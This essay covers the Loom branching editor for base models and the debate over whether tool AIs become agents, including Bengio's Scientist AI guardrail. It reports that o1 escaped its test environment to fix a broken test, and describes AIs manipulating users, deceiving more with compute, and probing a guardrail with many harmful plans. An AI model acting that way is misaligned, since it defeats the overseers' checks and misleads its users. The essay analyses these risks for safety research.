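A person can steer a base model by having it write several continuations, keeping the one she likes best, and repeating. This is a way for her to supply all the goals and leave only the writing to the model. Janus built a text editor called Loom for this purpose.

### How Loom works

Loom stores text as a tree, in which every passage can have several possible next passages. Suppose the doctoral student wants more from her imaginary referee:

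1. She types the opening of the referee's report and asks for eight continuations of about 60 words.
2. She reads all eight and picks one.
3. She cuts it off after the second sentence, where it stops being interesting, and changes a word.
4. She asks for eight more continuations from that point.
5. Three rounds later, the referee is bogged down in statistics. She goes back to the first eight and follows one she had passed over.

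Loom keeps abandoned branches, so the user can go back without losing any text. According to *loom*, socketteer's public code repository for the tool, she can also bookmark passages or replace a single word with an alternative from the model.

The design came from frustration with an earlier program. In 2020, Janus used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that showed one continuation at a time. A retry took about 15 seconds, and the first attempt was usually far worse than what the model could produce with luck. Often several continuations seemed worth following, but the game couldn't store them, so Janus saved them in linked documents. When there were too many, Janus made a web page that ran many copies of the game and showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

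The name came from one of these sessions. A character in a story described a "Loom of Time", and Janus steered another character into asking about it. In one of the branches, the model wrote an operating manual for the loom, which Janus hadn't expected.

### How many continuations to read

If a share *p* of the continuations is good, the chance that at least one of *n* continuations is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

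| Continuations read | One in 10 is good | One in 50 is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 64% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% |

Someone who stops at the first good continuation will read ten on average in the first case and 50 in the second.

The same arithmetic explains why Janus usually branched again within a paragraph. Suppose the student wants 40 good paragraphs in a row, and one continuation in ten is good at each point. If she chooses after every paragraph, she reads about 400. If she instead compared complete drafts from the model, only one in 10⁴⁰ would be good throughout.

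Even 400 paragraphs of 100 words each take her nearly three hours to read at 250 words a minute. She reads 40,000 words to get a text of 4,000. A faster model wouldn't shorten those hours, because she spends them reading.

She also has to recognise a good paragraph when she sees one. Suppose she approves every good paragraph, but also one in 20 bad ones. If one continuation in ten is good, about 31 per cent of the paragraphs she keeps will be bad. If only one in 50 is good, about 71 per cent will be. Reading more continuations doesn't lower these percentages, because she will also find more bad ones that convince her. A model that is only occasionally brilliant is therefore most useful to someone with very good judgement, and riskier for a student still learning the field.

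### How much of the text the reader determines

In information theory, a choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. Choosing one of eight continuations therefore supplies at most three bits, and 40 such choices supply at most 120.

The finished text has about 24,000 characters. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on Gwern.net, suggests that English may carry less than half a bit per character, at least where the wording is easy to predict. At half a bit per character, specifying the text exactly would take 12,000 bits. The student's choices would account for 1 per cent of these, and random sampling for nearly all the rest.

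Her influence still isn't trivial, since 120 bits are enough to single out one possibility from about 10³⁶, and a single choice may decide whether the referee accepts the paper. But each choice carries too few bits for her to decide everything, which fits Janus's experience of controlling only a limited amount at once.

The true figure is probably well below 120, because anyone would have made some of the same choices. If six of the eight continuations are gibberish, the student expresses her own preference only between the other two, which conveys at most one bit.

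The Gwern.net essay does a similar count for an illustration its author made with Midjourney, an image generator. Choosing among four pictures five to ten times supplied less than 20 bits, about as much as an eight-word prompt. With the other settings and edits, the total was less than 65 bits, compared with less than ten for a typical blog illustration. The author guesses that this sixfold increase took about 100 times the effort.

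Typing adds information much faster than choosing does. If the student types a word that the model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, she adds about ten bits, more than three rounds of choosing from eight. Janus contributed mainly by selecting, but also typed single words or the first half of a sentence. Reynolds and McDonell noticed in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) that people became passive when an interface made it easy to generate text and hard to edit it. They had only five test users, but the problem is worth taking seriously because, by the calculation above, such an interface discourages the most efficient kind of steering.

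Bits measure how unexpected a contribution is, so a random word would score as highly as an inspired one. They show how much room the student has to steer, but not whether she steers somewhere worthwhile.

Reynolds and McDonell also point out that branching is useful only where the model is uncertain. If the model gives one word a 99 per cent chance of coming next, eight samples will all begin with that word about 92 per cent of the time. The student would do better to wait to branch until the text could plausibly go several ways.

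### Six months with GPT-3

Janus reports in *Cyborgism* that, over the six months, the number of continuations sampled at each point ranged from fewer than five on average to more than a hundred, depending on how soon a satisfactory one appeared. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest path to about 300.

Janus used these trees to draft posts from outlines, simulate researchers criticising an idea, and generate imaginary comment sections for unpublished drafts. It became a running joke that any idea a collaborator suggested had already appeared in GPT-3's output days or months before.

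Even so, the benefits Janus claimed for alignment research were mostly indirect. They say that in 2020 they described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, two years before it became widely known. They also credit the practice with helping them notice odd behaviour in models, and expected their skill at steering to carry over to stronger models. In *Language Ex Machina*, Janus says that generating a tree of continuations from that document helped them form ideas central to their writing on simulators.

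*Cyborgism* itself calls much of the evidence anecdotal. A dated text from 2020 could confirm that Janus understood chain-of-thought prompting early, but not that branching was the reason. Janus says that other people who spent hours a day with GPT-3 also knew about it, which suggests that time spent with the model mattered more than branching.

Few people seem to have tried to repeat the experience. One reader of the essay found Loom fun but sometimes frustrating, and Janus conceded that the public version was old and difficult to use. celeste (2023) later released *Loom*, an easier version that runs as a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes how a single keystroke generates a set of continuations from any point in a note. By February 2026, the plugin had been downloaded 6,302 times, including nine times in the latest week. It probably has far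 fewer users than that, since it has had 59 versions and one person may have downloaded several.

People who take to steering a model this way may find it hard to stop. Besides the warnings about immersion and lost sleep, one commenter on *Cyborgism* wrote that simulators can be addictive for someone trying to escape the real world. Janus thought Loom was at least less likely than a chatbot to make people emotionally attached, because a chatbot presents one stable character.

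In *Linus's stream*, Linus writes that other tools for exploring variations of a text made each of his ideas feel like one of many possible versions, "from which I've simply plucked one version". The protection Janus got from seeing many continuations at once may work the same way. It presumably weakens when someone stops looking at the alternatives and follows one story for 300 pages.

### Why assistants offer less to choose from

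Janus worked almost entirely with base models, partly because steering by selection depends on varied continuations, and assistant training tends to reduce that variety. In the story about the empty or ransacked room, for example, the base model gives "empty" a 60 per cent chance and "ransacked" 40 per cent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gets a score for each reply. If raters prefer the ransacked room, the model scores highest by writing "ransacked" every time.

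Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the preferred version by a factor that grows exponentially with its lead in the ratings. If the factor is 50, the odds of "ransacked" rise from 2:3 (40 per cent) to 100:3 (about 97 per cent). Eight samples from the base model will all contain the same word about 2 per cent of the time, leaving the student no choice to make. With the assistant, this happens about 79 per cent of the time.

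Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse". *Cyborgism* reports from experience that ChatGPT tends to answer a question in the same sort of way each time. Separate runs of one model also behaved much alike in the study where models chose their own goals, but that study had no base models for comparison. Some researchers are trying to recover the lost variety from assistants. Gwern.net's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists one paper on this, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

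Otherwise, the student needs a base model. socketteer gives instructions for running the base version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on a personal computer. A model labeled "base" may still have assistant habits, as the Qwen-2.5 models did. A quick check is to sample 20 continuations of the same opening and count how many develop it differently.

### Moving along a feature

The student can ask Loom for more continuations, but she has no control that makes them, say, more sceptical. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen describe interfaces with such controls in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could produce such an image from 40 numbers, called latent variables.

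To make a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some that aren't bold. The software averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts the non-bold average from the bold one. Adding a little of the difference to any font makes it bolder, and adding more makes it bolder still. The user can make a control for any quality she can illustrate with examples, even if she can't define it.

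The network had also learned some principles of type design. Thickening the lines of a capital "A" would by itself fill in the small enclosed space at the top, but the tool also lowered the crossbar, which kept the letter legible. It made mistakes too, such as leaving the tail off many capital "Q"s. In some models of faces, the control for smiling also made people look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. Someone using such a control may therefore change something they didn't intend to.

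Carter and Nielsen distinguish between handing a problem to a computer and using the computer to acquire new ways of thinking. Someone who uses the font tool long enough may start to think in terms of its controls even without it, just as people think in words or diagrams that others invented. This continues Engelbart's idea that tools change how people work, but Carter and Nielsen give examples and don't test whether users think differently afterwards.

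A November 2017 email that Dynamicland (2017) has put online contains a blunt objection to what appears to be a draft of the essay. The sender asks of a tool for sketching shoes and landscapes, "Isn't it just selection?", and asks what the human is creating. The same objection applies to Loom.

In their published essay, Carter and Nielsen accept that a model that perfectly reproduces its training data can't directly produce work based on new principles. They think such tools are most promising for everyday craft, which mostly recombines existing practices. But people can also give a model something unlike anything in its training. In one example, someone gave a spiral to a program that turned outlines of cats into pictures of cats, and it produced a striking spiral cat. The human contributed the strange outline, much as a Loom user contributes most when she types a word the model would hardly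 ever have chosen.

### When the AI does the prompting

*Pantheon Interface*, released in July 2024 as part of the cyborgism project, reverses the roles. The user types her thoughts one at a time, as if in a diary, and AI characters called "daemons" respond with questions and comments. She can ignore them and keep writing. Her notes form a tree, so she can return to an earlier thought and develop it differently.

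The developers had intended to build the daemons from base models, and found prompts that gave them interesting personalities. But a base model continues the kind of document it is given, and the user's notes looked nothing like the prompt. When the developers combined the two, the daemons always ended up producing nonsense. They therefore built the daemons from chat models and kept the base model for a minor job, predicting the user's next thought.

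The chat models then tended to repeat the same stock responses. To counter this, each daemon writes a long list of possible comments and narrows it down, favouring surprising ones. One user looked at the lists and thought many of the discarded questions were better than the ones he received, because obvious questions would have helped him. One of the developers had often felt the same.

Someone using Pantheon isn't a cyborg under the strict alignment definition, because the daemons have whatever tendencies their training gave them. Pantheon limits their influence by having the user write every sentence of the main text herself, though they can still affect what she thinks about next. In Loom, the model has fewer preferences of its own but writes most of the text.

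### Branching conversations with assistants

Some newer tools apply branching to ordinary chats. *ChatGraPhT* (2025) describes a prototype called ChatGPTree, in which the user could return to any reply and start a second conversation from it. The prototype displayed everything in one vertical column, which made the structure of a long conversation hard to see.

*Conversations in Space* (2026) put a branching canvas next to a normal chat window and observed how people used both in everyday life. They used the chat more often but spent longer at a time on the canvas, which they turned to mostly when they wanted an overview, an earlier version or an alternative. One participant had difficulty switching between the two, and another wasn't sure which earlier messages carried over to a new branch. Users could split a conversation but not merge two branches, so anyone who found a good idea in each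 had to combine them by hand.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) compared branched and linear conversations about programming. Branching improved the replies' focus by 4.6 per cent and their awareness of context by 6.8 per cent, but hardly changed their accuracy (*d* = 0.08, on a scale similar to Hedges' *g*). The overall improvement was only 2.5 per cent in absolute terms, but scores varied so little that the effect size was fairly large (*d* = 0.73). Branching helped when the alternatives were mutually exclusive, such as building a program as a single unit or as many small services. In a linear chat, the rejected plan is still in the model's context when it answers the final question.

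Branching here keeps irrelevant text away from an assistant. Janus described a different benefit, since Loom's branches give a person more continuations to choose from, so a good result for one benefit isn't evidence for the other.

A fair test of Loom would have to vary the branching and the model separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to write with a base model or an assistant, and to see either one continuation at a time or eight. Another group could write alone for the same number of hours, which would show whether the student could have used the three hours of reading better by writing alone.

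## Whether a useful tool can stay a tool

Someone using Loom keeps control by choosing every continuation herself. She could save hours of reading if a program chose for her, but then the program would be in control. Years before Loom existed, researchers were arguing about whether what they called a tool AI, which only gives people information, would remain a tool once it became very useful.

### AI that informs but does not act

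Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. The institute was a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute simply assumed a very intelligent AI would be an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice. The program doesn't act to maximise anything, so deceiving her would serve no purpose.

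In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool, and he expected the same of general AI.

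He answered three objections. Some people thought a powerful AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others thought it would need to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could say what data it wanted and why, and that people could later let it proceed without review on some steps that had proved reliable. The third objection was that some people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop them.

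A tool can gradually become an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described routinely turning one into the other. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent a natural progression, though he still got surprises despite long experience.

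### What it takes to explain a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought that "show the user a plan" sounded safe mainly because it was stated in English, and that the difficulties would appear when someone tried to write the program.

If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The program has to leave out nearly all of it, so it needs a way to decide which explanation is best. If it scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, it may do best by telling the player something false that leads her to the right move. Scoring them by the accuracy of what she comes to believe can also go wrong. In one reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself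 in despair. His death makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Some plans are also too difficult for anyone to check. If an AI predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They can still refuse to make it, but their approval adds little safety if they are taking the answer on trust.

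Yudkowsky also doubted that tools are the normal form of software. A computer moves data around in its memory without asking permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting the change to the driver. Most programs work this way, but people overlook them and notice the ones that consult the user.

His argument about explanations applies to an AI that chooses its words for their effect on the user. Google Maps avoids the problem because it always presents a route as a line on a map with a time beside it. A fixed format could prevent the problem in other tools too, but only for plans simple enough to fit the format, which would rule out a new drug or a company's five-year strategy.

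### Two advantages of agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that tools will lose out to agents. Half of the argument is economic. By Amdahl's law, if a person causes half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Customers also usually want the result rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach her destination and would be happy not to drive.

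YouTube, for example, moved from a system that predicted which video a user would watch next to one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, a researcher who worked on the change called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. She said the new system could lead users "toward a different state" rather than just recommend familiar things.

Branwen thinks even Google Maps is less of a tool than it looks. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, and so change the data it receives. Google presumably also tests different versions and keeps those that people use more. He calls the result a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. The goal arguably belongs to the company, but that distinction may not matter to drivers when the directions send too many of them down the same street.

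He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of hacking may slow the move to agents. His essay also lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which disagrees with him and argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

The other half of the argument is that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it can choose each test, it starts at 500 degrees and halves the remaining range every time, locating the answer to within one degree in ten tests. If it learns from tests someone else ran at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 on average to reach the same precision.

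Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns more if it can select more pictures of cats to train on. A robot arm that moves at random is unlikely ever to grip anything, so a record of its movements would probably contain no successes to learn from. AlphaGo, which plays the board game go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

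He also gives a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof concerns only performance, and an agent isn't safe just because it can refrain from acting.

"Action" has a very broad meaning in these examples. Choosing the next photograph to study, or playing a million games of go against oneself, requires no goal in the outside world. In the temperature example, the AI could recommend each of the ten tests and a technician could run them, which is the arrangement Karnofsky proposed. The learning advantage is a reason to build agents in the dangerous sense only where useful data comes from acting in the world too often, or too quickly, for a person to approve each step.

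Language models also complicate the argument because they learned a wide range of skills by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. But much of that text records what people did to achieve their aims, so predicting it teaches a model how agents behave. Branwen writes that he had considered the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Developers then needed to add only tools and a loop to turn such models into working agents.

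Developers have deliberately turned AI tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that AI labs want agents because their customers do. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even when developers don't intend it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

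A tool might itself recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its user's resources, which include the AI. If a shop owner asks how to cut her delivery costs, the cheapest plan may well be to let the AI book the couriers. This could be good advice from an AI with no desire for power, and she would have to give up a real saving to keep using the AI only as a tool.

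### The missile that steers itself

In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and Janus illustrate the same pressure with a missile. An engineer can make it more accurate by improving its shape and aiming mechanism, but only up to a limit, because nobody can predict every gust of wind or vibration. She can get past that limit by installing a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight. The missile is now much more useful because it does a little of the goal-directed work itself.

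The computer helps because information keeps arriving after the launch, when the engineer can no longer respond. The agent that repaired the shop's website had the same advantage, since it could time how long the page took to load after each change and try again. When events are slow enough, little is lost if a tool passes new information to a person and leaves the response to them, so a doctor choosing a treatment over several months needs a self-steering system much less than an engineer launching a missile does.

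Dupuis and Janus note that a tool can also become more useful without becoming any more of an agent, as Wikipedia would if it were more accurate. But they find it hard to imagine a very capable system of this kind, because most improvements seem to involve the machine doing more for itself. They also doubt claims that a system is not an agent because nobody used reinforcement learning or because it waits for approval. If the task consists of what an agent would normally do, the developers have probably built an agent in some new way.

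The same could happen to cyborgism. Suppose the doctoral student makes 40 choices in Loom, each among eight continuations. Each choice shows she preferred one text to seven others, so a log of the session contains 280 comparisons. Developers train scoring models on comparisons like these when they turn a base model into an assistant. A scoring model trained on enough sessions from enough users could pick the continuations, so nobody would have to spend three hours reading them.

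Dupuis and Janus warn that it will "always be really tempting" to collect data on how people steer and use it to automate the steering. Yet their own plan to tune a model to its user depends on such data, and a model that learns what its user tends to choose can also learn to choose without her. Developers could prevent this by not keeping this data, but the tool would then be harder to improve.

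### Tools that help everyone who builds AI

A tool that never becomes an agent can still speed up the development of agents. If it helps alignment researchers think, it will probably also help people trying to make AI more powerful. Dupuis and Janus worry most about this part of their plan, which they call its weakest link.

They hoped that a tool for exploring vague ideas might help alignment research more than research on AI capabilities. Capabilities research mostly proceeds by trial and error, with quick feedback and a lot of mathematics. Alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, and often has no experiment to settle a question. But it may be like this only because the field is young, in which case the difference would shrink as it matured. And if capabilities researchers have got this far without understanding much about how intelligence works, better thinking might help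 them a great deal.

The proposed safeguards start with mild ones, such as not demonstrating new tools in public and not making them easy to use straight away. If those aren't enough, the developers would keep important parts of the code secret and restrict access. If the risk still seemed too great, they would have to abandon that line of work or shut down the whole project.

Dupuis and Janus expected the mild safeguards to become less effective as the tools improved. An awkward program that helps a little isn't worth learning, so it's easy to keep within a small community. If it doubled researchers' output, other people would notice the results and work hard to get or copy it. Even limited spread could matter. If AI developers outnumbered alignment researchers by 50 to one, the tool would have as many users among developers as among alignment researchers once one in 50 developers adopted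 it.

Loom has only partly stayed within the community. Janus said in the comments that newer versions were proprietary or not publicly available, but didn't say that safety was the reason. Other people have since released versions that anyone can install. This probably did little harm, because Loom never became popular enough to test the safeguards. The autonomous agents that now do research are a harder case, because the same agent can work on both safety and more powerful models.

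### Asking a predictor for useful text

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how to use a very powerful language model that only predicts. They think this is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level out of such models.

They compare the model to a system that predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the camera, the picture looks the same, so the system can predict it perfectly without revealing that the diamond is gone. A language model's "camera" is the process that gathers text from the internet, so the model predicts what people will write, whether or not it is true.

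This makes it dangerous to plan directly with a predictor. Someone who always took the action predicted to produce the most smiling faces on camera might end up with people who only looked happy. Hubinger and colleagues instead suggest "conditioning" the model, which means giving it some text and having it predict what would go with that text. The student could supply the start of a researcher's project and ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have done in between.

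The model treats the text it is given as evidence about the world, and may draw conclusions the user didn't intend. Hubinger gives himself as an example. If a model has little information about him and is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it may infer that he has gone home to his family. If it has information that he grew up there, it may instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

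It would be much worse if the model inferred that a dangerous AI wrote the text. Suppose AI systems write a tenth of research reports in the period the model is simulating. If the student asks for a useful but ordinary report, a fifth of human reports and half of AI reports might match her request. There is then about a 22 per cent chance that the simulated report comes from an AI. If she instead asks for a brilliant solution to a problem nobody has solved, perhaps one human report in 1,000 would contain it, but one AI report in 20. The chance then rises to about 85 per cent. Her more ambitious request makes the model much more likely to imitate an AI, which may have aims of its own.

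The text could then contain a subtle flaw or an attempt to manipulate her, even though the model has no such aims. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to trusting a person who is doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence. Such an imitation can give bad advice even if it isn't superintelligent.

Their main remedy is to choose conditions that point to human authors. If the student dates the report 2015 and the model puts the share of AI-written reports from that year at one in 10,000, the chance falls to about half a per cent. But a date is just more text, and people can fake it or get it wrong. A model given a startling breakthrough dated 2015 might reasonably treat the date as wrong.

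All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that predicts well as a means of gaining power. They consider prediction the easiest goal to train into a model because it is simple. But they are unsure whether their account fits a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it may not apply to most of the assistants people now use.

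### Predictions that come true because people read them

Even an honest prediction can change what happens. Suppose the public reads a model's forecast of whether a bank will collapse. If it gives a 5 per cent chance, customers stay calm and 5 per cent of such banks collapse. If it gives 99 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and 99 per cent collapse, so either forecast would be accurate.

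The penalty used to train base models averages 0.20 for the 5 per cent forecast and only 0.06 for the 99 per cent forecast, because the 99 per cent forecast leaves less uncertainty. If developers trained the model on the outcomes of its published forecasts, they would therefore reward it for causing bank runs. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described this danger in 2012. Training on existing text gives no such reward. But a model that accounted for its own influence would still have two accurate forecasts to choose from, and accuracy alone would give it no reason to choose the harmless one.

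### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be non-agentic by design. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

Scientist AI has a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. If a drug company announces that its new drug is safe, a base model can continue the announcement in the same confident style. Scientist AI is supposed to consider why the company would have written it. The drug may be safe, or the company may want to sell it, and the system looks for the theories that best fit both the announcement and the rest of its data.

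The answer should then weight each theory by its probability. Suppose the system gives a 70 per cent chance to a theory on which the drug harms 1 per cent of patients, and a 30 per cent chance to one on which it harms 20 per cent. The probability that a patient is harmed is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7 per cent. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would estimate 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want explicit uncertainty mainly to prevent this kind of overconfidence. Users could also ask for the reasons behind each step, as scientists do when they review one another's work.

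Several features are meant to stop the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens when people use its answers, so it gets no reward for influencing people. The objective also has only one best solution, which the system should come closer to with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues say that current AI systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

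To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, the system can answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. For the bank, it would estimate the chance of collapse if nobody read its forecast. This removes the reward for starting a panic, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. A traffic forecast that ignored its effect on drivers could send them all down the same quiet street. The method therefore suits questions whose answers the forecast can't change, such as whether a protein folds in a certain way.

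Bengio and colleagues also reply to Branwen's point that agents learn better because they can choose their data. They say a system can use probabilities to design experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't need a reinforcement learning agent. The system could calculate which temperature test would reduce its uncertainty most, and the technician would still decide whether to run it.

### A non-agentic check on agents

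Scientist AI could help scientists directly, or help researchers build more intelligent AI more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents built by others. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm and block the action if the risk was above a limit set by people. If the agent proposed giving the drug to a large group of patients and the limit was 2 per cent, the guardrail would block it, even though its most probable theory put the risk at 1 per cent.

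This partly answers the economic argument for agents. The customer still gets an agent, and a software guardrail slows it down less than a person would. The guardrail also doesn't need goals of its own, and without them it has no reason to side with the agent it is checking.

The guardrail needs to know what counts as harm, but Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to write down the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Their system could treat the meaning of a rule as uncertain too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a rule against deceiving customers covers a certain advertisement, the guardrail can count that as a 10 per cent risk. This is safer than relying on a single reading. But the system has to learn the possible readings from what people have written, and it may miss one that nobody thought of.

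Small risks also add up. Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions by the company's agents. If a guardrail allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, a billion actions could cause as many as 1,000 serious harms on average. A stricter limit would reduce that number, but the guardrail would have to estimate extremely small probabilities correctly.

An agent that wanted to get past the guardrail could look for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. People should therefore stop an agent after a few refusals. More computing power should make the guardrail more accurate, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but a guardrail that is accurate on average could still be wrong about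 the unusual plans that a determined agent would look for.

These objections concern a design, since the 2025 paper is an argument and a research plan with no equations. The case for Scientist AI will be much stronger if a working version predicts harm from real agents' actions better than an ordinary language model given the same task.

People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use Scientist AI to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. Programmers can separate calculation from execution, as in Karnofsky's distinction, but they can also easily reconnect them. The system's honesty wouldn't prevent this, and its accuracy would make the resulting agent more capable.

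Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may deliberately release dangerous agents for profit or because they want AI to replace humanity. They hope their proposal will persuade developers and governments to invest in a safer path, and they offer the guardrail in case society builds the agents anyway. Whoever runs a powerful Scientist AI would therefore have to control who can query it and which software can connect to it.
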